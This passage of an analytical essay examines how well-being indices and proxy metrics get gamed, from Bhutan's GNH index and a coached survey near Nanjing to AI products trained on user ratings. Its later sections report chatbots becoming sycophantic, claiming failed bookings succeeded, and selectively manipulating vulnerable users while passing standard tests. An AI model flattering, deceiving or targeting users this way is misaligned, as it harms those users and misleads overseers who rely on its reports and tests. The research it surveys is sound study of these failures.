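| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction 1/3, spirituality 1/3, positive emotions 1/6, negative emotions 1/6 | Negative emotions | 0.83 |
| Health | Healthy days 0.3, disability 0.3, mental health 0.3, self-rated health 0.1 | Self-rated health | 0.90 |
| Time use | Work 0.5, sleep 0.5 | Work | 0.50 |
| Education | Literacy 0.3, schooling 0.3, knowledge 0.2, values 0.2 | Literacy, schooling, knowledge | 0.20 |
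| Culture | Craft skills 0.3, cultural participation 0.3, native language 0.2, traditional etiquette 0.2 | Traditional etiquette | 0.80 |
| Good governance | Political participation 0.4, services 0.4, government performance 0.1, rights 0.1 | Political participation, government performance | 0.50 |
| Community | Donations 0.3, safety 0.3, community ties 0.2, family 0.2 | Donations | 0.70 |
| Ecology | Wildlife damage 0.4, urban issues 0.4, responsibility 0.1, ecological issues 0.1 | Wildlife damage | 0.60 |
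| Living standards | Income 1/3, assets 1/3, housing 1/3 | Income | 0.67 |

The domain scores add up to 5.7 out of 9, or 63.3%, so Dawa does not yet count as happy. To meet the cut-off for political participation, she must say she will vote in the next election and have attended at least one local meeting in the past year. She plans to vote but hasn't been to a meeting. If she goes to one, her score rises by 4.4 points to 67.8%, and she counts as happy.

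One meeting changes Dawa's contribution to the national index much more than it changes her own score. Someone who is not yet happy contributes their own score, while a happy person contributes 1, as though they met every cut-off. The meeting therefore raises Dawa's contribution from 0.63 to 1.

### What the cut-offs reward

Income above the cut-off adds nothing to the index, so a government can't make up for people's lack of sleep by making rich people richer. No single indicator is worth more than 5.6 points, however extreme its value. Capping each proxy in this way seems to give some protection in practice. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) reports that 41% of the richest fifth of Bhutanese were not yet happy, while 29% of the poorest fifth were happy.

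The index still allows other trade-offs. A person who meets every cut-off could lose every indicator under health, education and community and still contribute a full 1 to the index, because the other six of the nine domains give a score of 66.7%. People classed as happy in 2022 met 72.8% of the weighted indicators on average, so they missed more than a quarter.

The second cut-off also makes some improvements raise the index far more than others. The 45.5% of people classed as "narrowly happy" score between 50% and 66%, with an average of 59.7%. Raising one of them from that average to the 66% cut-off takes a gain of 6.3 points and adds 0.40 to that person's contribution to the index. The same gain for someone at the "unhappy" group's average of 45.2% adds only 0.063. A ministry that cared only about the index would therefore help people just below the cut-off first and the least happy people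 last.

The same incentive exists within each indicator. Cutting a farmer's working day from 14 hours to 9 earns no credit, but cutting it from 8 hours and 10 minutes to 8 hours does.

### Has Bhutan gamed its own index?

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNH index | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 |
| Share of people who are happy | 40.9% | About 43% | 48.1% |
| Average score of everyone else | 56.6% | About 57% | 57.9% |

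Between 2010 and 2022 the index rose by 3.8 points on a scale of 100. If we average everyone's actual score, counting happy people at about 73% instead of 100%, the rise is 1.8 points, from 63.3% to 65.1%. More than half of the apparent progress therefore comes from counting people at 100% once they pass the threshold for being happy.

This doesn't mean that officials were steering people over the 66% threshold. If everyone who became happy had stopped at exactly 66%, and nobody else had changed, the average score among happy people would have fallen from 73% to about 72%, but it fell only to 72.8%. The share of unhappy people also fell, from 10.4% to 6.4%, which we would not expect if the government had neglected the people furthest below the threshold.

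Other details of the 2022 survey are also evidence against the index having been deliberately exaggerated. Women made up about 63% of the weighted sample but less than half of the population, and their index was lower than men's (0.762 compared with 0.814). Correcting the balance would raise the national figure to about 0.789, so the error made the government look worse. When Bhutan's statisticians changed the official poverty line, the researchers kept the old one and adjusted it for rising prices so that the income cut-off stayed comparable. The cut-off for spirituality rose from 12 in the 2010 version to 13 in the 2022 report, which makes the index harder to improve.

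The researchers also reported that healthy days, mental health, and cultural and political participation all got worse between 2015 and 2022. The index still rose, mainly because housing, income, schooling, services and literacy improved. The cut-offs stop a person's wealth from making up for their lack of sleep, but better housing in one village can still offset worse mental health in another. Positive emotions did improve, but anyone targeting how people feel would need to look at the separate indicators.

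The most flattering figure came from the press. Asia News Network (2023) took the share of Bhutanese who meet at least half of the weighted indicators, 93.6%, and described it as the share who "report feeling happy". This share includes people like Dawa, whom the index does not count as happy because its cut-off is 66%. Lowering the cut-off to 50% nearly doubles the number of people counted as happy. Ura and colleagues considered the lower cut-off for 2010 but rejected it because only a tenth of the population would then have seemed to need help.

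### How much pressure the index was under

The absence of known gaming is good evidence that an index resists it only if someone had a strong reason to game the index. Bhutan did attach some incentives to its index. Ura and colleagues wanted ministries to see their achievements reflected in the next index, and the OECD describes the index as an incentive for government, charities and businesses. The 2008 version helped shape tools for screening new policies and projects, which used the indicators as a checklist of what a proposal might affect. The index later became the basis for the key results that national plans aimed to achieve. For the 2022 report, researchers also reviewed the ministries' annual performance agreements and classified initiatives by how likely they were to improve each indicator.

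Using indicators as a checklist creates little incentive to optimize them, because an official who wants to approve a dam has to consider its effects on wildlife and sleep but gains nothing from a higher survey score years later. The survey is also too infrequent to guide an official determined to raise the score. Ura and colleagues hoped to repeat it every two years or so, but it has produced three values in twelve years. A minister who tried a new policy in 2016 had to wait until 2023 to see the result, and by then a pandemic had affected the same indicators.

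Bhutan shows small signs of directing effort at the indicators. After political participation fell, the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies suggested making it easier to vote and running campaigns to revive a sense of civic duty. Easier voting gives people something they may want, but a campaign might only persuade more of them to tell an interviewer that they intend to vote, which is half of what the indicator measures.

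Bhutan's most prominent numerical targets are now economic. The Bhutanese's *13th plan to be economy focused and responds to mass migration* reports that the five-year plan that began in 2024 aims to "re-balance" GNH towards the economy, because economic development had lagged behind other areas. According to the National Assembly of Bhutan's *Presentation on the 13th Plan*, one performance indicator is to double GDP from 2.5 billion to 5 billion US dollars by 2029. BBS's *PM says Bhutan on track for USD 10bn economy by 2034* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the prime minister said GDP had reached 3.5 billion dollars, though he still described the goal as a high-income GNH economy. Bhutan's experience therefore shows that a composite index can survive light pressure for a decade, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a minister's job depended on the index.

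### Happy Jiangyin and the Nanjing answer booklet

Officials in Jiangsu had more to gain from good numbers. NPR's *Chinese Experiment Seeks Secrets To Happiness* describes "Happy Jiangyin", a programme in which a rich city set targets that were supposed to add up to happiness. They included employment, health care, the number of doctors and charitable giving, which was to exceed $7.35 per person each year. The programme won a national award for innovation in local government. After four years, official figures showed that urban salaries had risen by 48% and rural unemployment had fallen to 2.9%.

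Robb Willer, a sociologist who visited the city, saw new civic centres and centres for older people, and counted these and a reduction in inequality as clear improvements. But he wondered how hard it was to join the community whose results the city reported, since strict entry rules could keep the numbers high. Average urban income in Jiangyin was also already four times the national average, and without a similar city that had no happiness targets, nobody can tell how much of the progress would have happened anyway. A charity target is also easy to game, for example if employers deduct the donation from their workers' wages.

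The story from Nanjing, the provincial capital, is more dramatic but less well documented. It appeared in a local newspaper, *Nanjing Morning News*. A blogger, Guo Yukuan, retold it, the blog EastSouthWestNorth translated his post into English, and China Digital Times republished the translation. The details below come from that republished translation, so some may have changed in the retelling or translation.

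Jiangsu's provincial government arranged a telephone survey to measure how prosperous people were. In Shiqiao, a town in Nanjing's Pukou district, villagers received a booklet of sample answers to 16 questions. The booklet's answer for the family's income in 2008 was more than 8,000 yuan. The last question asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, and the booklet's answer was between 90 and 100. Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who was called and gave the booklet's answers.

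On the day of the survey, many telephones in the area stopped working, and more than a hundred people went to complain. Most of those affected were poor or had argued with officials. Service returned in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

If the account is accurate, the officials used two methods that each raised several proxies at once. The booklet changed the answers on both income and happiness, and the dead telephone lines removed people who would probably have scored low on both. Each villager answered all 16 questions of the Nanjing survey by telephone, so the officials did not have to manipulate each question separately. The care home's contractor, by contrast, had to tamper with four separate instruments.

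Checking the answers against each other would have made matters worse, because a statistician who saw that the happiest villages also reported good incomes would have trusted both figures more. The answers might still have looked suspicious, since real villagers rarely all rate their happiness between 90 and 100. Visiting a few houses, or comparing the answers with records kept by someone other than the village officials, would have been a better test.

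Bhutan's index has the same weakness, although nobody seems to have exploited it. Its 33 indicators cover very different parts of life, but they all come from one interview, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms the index measures many traits by one method. Even income, livestock and hours of sleep are self-reported. Some households had answered another survey six months earlier, and Ura and colleagues noticed that their answers about assets, rooms and building materials differed between the two surveys by more than real changes could explain.

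### The case against making happiness a goal

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus accept that surveys of life satisfaction work well while nothing depends on them. But they argue that a national happiness index almost inevitably stops being trustworthy as soon as a government makes it an official goal.

One reason national happiness indices become less reliable once they are policy targets is that citizens start to answer strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government may claim to be less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government may claim to be happier. Nobody can check their answers, so they risk little more than a slightly guilty conscience by lying.

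Governments can manipulate a national happiness index at almost every stage. They can influence the public mood through the media, put the survey questions in a favourable order, leave out prisoners, or follow up non-respondents more persistently in prosperous areas than in poor ones. They can also discard very low answers as insincere, or replace the official measure with a more flattering one.

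The argument about citizens seems the weaker of the two. In a survey of 11,000 people, a respondent who answers 0 instead of 10 lowers the national average by less than a thousandth of a point, so lying achieves almost nothing. Some people may still do it to express anger, just as people vote in elections they can't swing. But lower scores among a government's opponents would not prove they were lying, because they may really feel worse when the other side is in power.

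The argument about governments is stronger, but Frey and Gallus support it with examples from economic statistics, such as hidden public debt in Greece and Italy. *Happiness and Public Policies*, a chapter by Frey on the website of Bhutan's happiness research centre, adds that Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the real rate was about 24%. These cases show that some governments falsify numbers that matter to voters, but not that every government does or that a happiness index must become useless. Nanjing is closer to the kind of evidence required, but the provincial government there apparently wanted an honest survey, and village officials spoiled it.

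That difference affects the choice of remedy. Frey doubts that giving the index to an independent statistical office would work, since even central banks that are independent on paper tend to give in to governments, and academics who depend on public money may be reluctant to criticize. Independence would also not have been enough in the Nanjing case, because even honest statisticians in the capital could not have corrected for a booklet and a telephone fault in a town they had never visited.

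Frey and Gallus prefer many indicators, including national income, unemployment and inflation, because a government finds it harder to distort many numbers than one, and observers can notice when the indicators conflict. Frey would also like trade unions, environmental groups and others to publish their own happiness indices and argue about them in public. He does not want anyone to merge the results, because he thinks citizens should compare the indices and decide for themselves which ones matter.

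This is a reason to use several measures without combining them into one score. Their errors are likely to differ, since a union probably has reasons to make workers look unhappy and a government has reasons to make them look happy. A result on which they agree therefore deserves some trust. The disadvantage, which Frey and Gallus mention themselves, is that a government with many measures can always promote the one that has just gone up. Frey and Gallus also expect objective indicators to be safer than subjective ones. That is probably true of tax records or market prices, but the Nanjing booklet gave people an income to report as well as a happiness score.

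Alois Stutzer, an economist who has often worked with Frey, reached a similar conclusion in 2019 in *Happiness and Public Policy*. He rejects the idea that governments should maximize a total happiness score, partly because of the same incentives to manipulate and misreport. He also points out that people care about how decisions are made as well as their results, and that a government that simply maximized a score would ignore the process. Stutzer would use happiness research to diagnose problems and compare institutions, and leave the decisions to democratic debate.

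### Publishing the numbers without rewarding them

Many countries do something close to what Stutzer recommends. In a foreword to *GNH 2022*, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, writes that about 70% of OECD countries have national well-being frameworks. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, has asked large samples of adults since 2011 how satisfied they are with life, how worthwhile it feels, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. It publishes the four results separately, and officials don't earn bonuses when the scores rise.

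Frey and Gallus list Britain among the countries whose governments had declared happiness a prime goal, so their theory implies that its figures should already be unreliable. That seems too strong. A declaration gives a minister some reason to want better numbers, but much less than a village official has when his superiors will soon judge him by a survey. The harm probably depends on who gains from a high score and whether that person can reach the respondents. British ministers gain a little and can't easily reach them, whereas the Nanjing officials could gain a lot and lived close to the people surveyed.

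Removing the rewards for better happiness statistics takes away a reason to manipulate them, but also a reason to make people happier. The statistics may then have little effect on policy, since a government can publish a fall in life satisfaction every year and do nothing about it.

### One question or many?

Researchers also disagree about what a country should measure. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to one question, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they can imagine for themselves. In 2025, Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, who lead a large international survey called the Global Flourishing Study, argued for measuring many dimensions of well-being. The report's editors defended the single question in February 2026.

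The choice of measure affects how countries rank. Hilotin (2026), in *World's happiest countries*, notes that Finland comes first for life satisfaction, while a rival survey puts Indonesia first. Years earlier, NPR found that 87% of Chinese people in one survey were satisfied with the way things were going in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed, while another survey ranked China 128th out of 150 for happiness. These surveys may all have been accurate, because being satisfied with one's country is different from being satisfied with one's life.

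When people answer a single question about their happiness, each person decides what matters. The designers of a composite index have to decide this for everyone, including how much sleep should count relative to literacy. Ura and colleagues openly call their final choice of weights arbitrary, although they tested how much other weights would change the results. However, a government can't tell from a score of 6 on the ladder whether to build a clinic or shorten the working day. The separate indicators in a composite index at least show where people are doing badly.

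Neither is clearly harder to game. The table compares the ladder question with a composite index whose indicators all come from the same interview.

| Way to raise the score | One ladder question | Many indicators, one interview |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people what to answer | One sentence is enough | A booklet is enough |
| Keep unhappy people out of the sample | Works | Works |
| Put cheerful questions first | Works | Affects mainly the subjective indicators |
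| Improve whatever is cheapest | Works only if people then rate their lives higher | Works |
| Change a weight or cut-off | Nothing to change | Works |

A composite index is somewhat better protected against passing moods. Life satisfaction makes up only 3.7% of Bhutan's index, so a trick that raised it alone would have little effect. But a composite is more vulnerable to a government that looks for the easiest ways to raise the score within the rules. In Bhutan's index, a household can meet the cut-off for assets by owning two appliances from a list that includes televisions and mobile phones. Giving a cheap phone to a family that has only a television is worth 3.7 points, enough to move someone who scores 63% above the threshold for being counted as happy. The phone may be useful, but it is unlikely to turn an unhappy life into a happy one. It would raise the ladder score only if the family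 thought their lives had improved.

The single question therefore seems safer with an honest government that is under pressure to show results, but if the government is dishonest, who asks the questions matters more than how many there are. Bhutan's researchers took a small step in this direction by comparing the survey's answers on mental health with the number of disorders in the annual health bulletin. A village official who wanted to falsify both would have to coach people on their survey answers and also alter the hospital's records.

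## AI products trained on several signals from their users

The officials near Nanjing could coach people only before a survey, but a company that runs a chatbot or social-media feed collects its users' reactions every day and can train the product on them. The product that interacts with users then also learns what gets high scores from them. These companies mostly optimize for immediate approval or time spent, which are at best proxies for momentary pleasure. Some researchers have also measured broader well-being, such as people's satisfaction with their social lives.

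### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal,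 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a proxy can favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job tomorrow without any savings. A frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on expected ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 10. The frank reply scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply averages 7.5 and the frank reply 7. The flattering reply scores higher overall whenever the ratings have more than about 43% of the weight.

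Thumbs ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to like agreement, and training selects for replies that exploit this bias. The frank reply would win here under the minimum rule, by 6 to 5, but the rule would not help if flattery also raised the primary signal.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, and the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this test had many of the same errors as the new reward signal. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

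OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were the measure least like the ratings, so their disagreement should have counted for more. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell how many false alarms a stricter rule would cause.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less if the chatbot had changed what satisfies them, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice and the junk food.

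### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI did not publish its weights, but Meta published those from a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot. They then trained three versions of a language model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and tested them on real users.

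| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The moderate version's figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions. A 16% drop in helpfulness is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' description of helpfulness and safety as largely maintained.

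The use of "bye" increased because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example when the user typed gibberish. This is a causal Goodhart effect, since a pleasant conversation can lead to both a farewell and a heart, but an early farewell doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

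Before anyone optimized for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Neither result indicated that training would produce needless farewells.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the moderate version. They also suggest using a cut-off to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

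### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users give high ratings to harmful replies. Language models stood in for real users and rated a chatbot's replies in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones.

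When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users' destructive habits and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users exploitable. Even when the share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from background notes about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. This behaviour is easy to miss, because if 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none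 of them.

The researchers tried two safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This didn't help much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.
- They had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the chatbot replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking.

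The filter works like a sufficiency cut-off on a second proxy, so if the AI judge can't recognize subtle manipulation, training pushes the chatbot towards it.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not change. We would expect this if the chatbot misbehaves only with certain people and the tests don't include them.

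The simulation shows that such targeting is possible, but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they say their conversations about risky decisions are unrealistic. Similar problems did appear in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later studies of real users support the weaker claim that people often give good ratings to replies that don't serve them well.

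### Ranking by engagement and by stated preference

Social-media companies have combined signals from their users for much longer. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for two minutes. All ten are proxies of the same kind, and they mostly track wanting rather than liking.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what people said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets.

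| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The algorithm made users feel both happier and angrier, so someone who measured only happiness would have concluded that it was good for them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm also increased the time people spent on the site, but users in this study liked its choices only slightly more overall and liked its political choices less.

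Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger than the engagement ranking and made readers happier. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones contained much less hostility towards the other side, without increasing the amount of content from the reader's own side. Using a measure only to break ties is a cautious way to add it, since it never overrules the main measure.

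Nobody used the simulated feed, which drew on only about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The study also measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, so it can't show how either ranking affects people over months. A real platform would also have to predict most users' survey answers, because few users respond to surveys.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests in which the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained its recommender on a reward model, on direct feedback from users, or on both. In the main app, the reward model increased follows of other accounts by 7.3%, direct feedback by 2.0%, and the combination by 8.5%. Time in the app rose by 0.27% to 0.30%, with direct feedback slightly ahead. In a lighter version of the app, the reward model alone increased follows more than the combination did (12.2%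 against 11.7%). Combining signals therefore had no consistent advantage even on engagement, and none of these figures measures viewers' happiness.

### Good ratings and later outcomes

In January 2026, Anthropic reported on conversations in which its chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-ups than average.

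Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Regret was one of the signs Anthropic's classifiers looked for, which makes this drop less surprising. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave good ratings. Asking people again later may therefore catch advice they regret, but it won't catch a false belief they still hold. The people who chose to rate conversations may also differ from other users.

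A randomized trial gives better evidence about cause and effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

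This difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. People in both groups also spent about the same amount of time with others, so the chatbot didn't make them withdraw. Still, session ratings and well-being moved in opposite directions, which is a problem for anyone who uses the ratings as a proxy for well-being. Letting users choose their chatbot might not solve this, since 54.6% of 500 people in another experiment by the same team chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three kinds.

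Following a chatbot's advice is also a poor sign that the advice helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better or worse than that of people who had chatted about hobbies, so the trial also provides no evidence that one such conversation does lasting harm.

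Users' ratings of a chatbot can also disagree with the length of their conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but they exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 per discussion, against 3.28). A company that tracked only conversation length would have missed the difference in how people rated the two.

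### How developers propose to measure well-being

By the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had begun to study its users' emotional well-being. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to this work, which included a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab. But OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

The Hume Initiative publishes guidelines for AI that responds to human emotion. Its *Measuring Well-being* recommends using several complementary measures, because none is perfect, and warns developers not to improve one at the expense of another. It puts reports of present emotions, mental-health questionnaires and expressions such as laughter in its top tier. Life satisfaction and sleep quality come next. The lowest tier includes user satisfaction, since smokers may be satisfied with tobacco, and heart rate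 and sweating, because their meaning depends heavily on context.

The guidelines call for more measures as the risk and the number of users rise. A high-risk application with over a million daily users should track at least four measures in at least 10,000 randomly chosen people every day and publish the results. Anything that people use for more than an hour a day on average counts as high-risk. The guidelines also call for experiments before release and, where possible, for measuring emotions days or weeks after use.

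This is sensible advice, but averages could still hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose a new version of a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2% of users by 2 points on a 10-point scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by only 0.04 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, a comparison of 10,000 users of each version could easily miss that change. Comparing only the roughly 200 vulnerable users in each group would clearly reveal the harm, but the company would first have to know who they are.

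### What was optimized and what was measured

| Case | What somebody optimized | What somebody measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, including thumbs ratings | Test results, users' ratings and usage, testers' impressions |
| Meta's chatbot | Helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts | Real hearts, and helpfulness and safety scores |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Harmful behaviour |
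| Twitter | Predicted engagement | Readers' emotions and stated preferences |
| Kuaishou | A reward model, direct feedback or both | Follows and time in the app |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Nothing during the trial; instructions made the chatbot sycophantic | Session ratings and social satisfaction |

These cases show that immediate approval and engagement are risky targets. But no one in these cases trained a product on a combination that included users' later well-being and then checked whether their lives improved. It is therefore still unknown from these cases whether adding a good measure of well-being would make the combination safe, or whether training would teach the product to raise that measure too without improving users' lives.

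Companies also publish too little for outsiders to separate the causes. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, so its account of the thumbs ratings is plausible but does not come from a controlled test. Meta's experiment is more informative because Meta changed only the weight on hearts, but it covers one chatbot and one kind of reaction.

Measuring and optimizing are also harder to separate than the table suggests. If a company tests 50 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best well-being score, it is optimizing that score even without training on it. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor in a similar way, to block the release of versions predicted to earn fewer hearts. A company that wants a measure to be an independent check therefore has to keep it out of routine release decisions as well as training,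 or the company will gradually select for the measure's errors.
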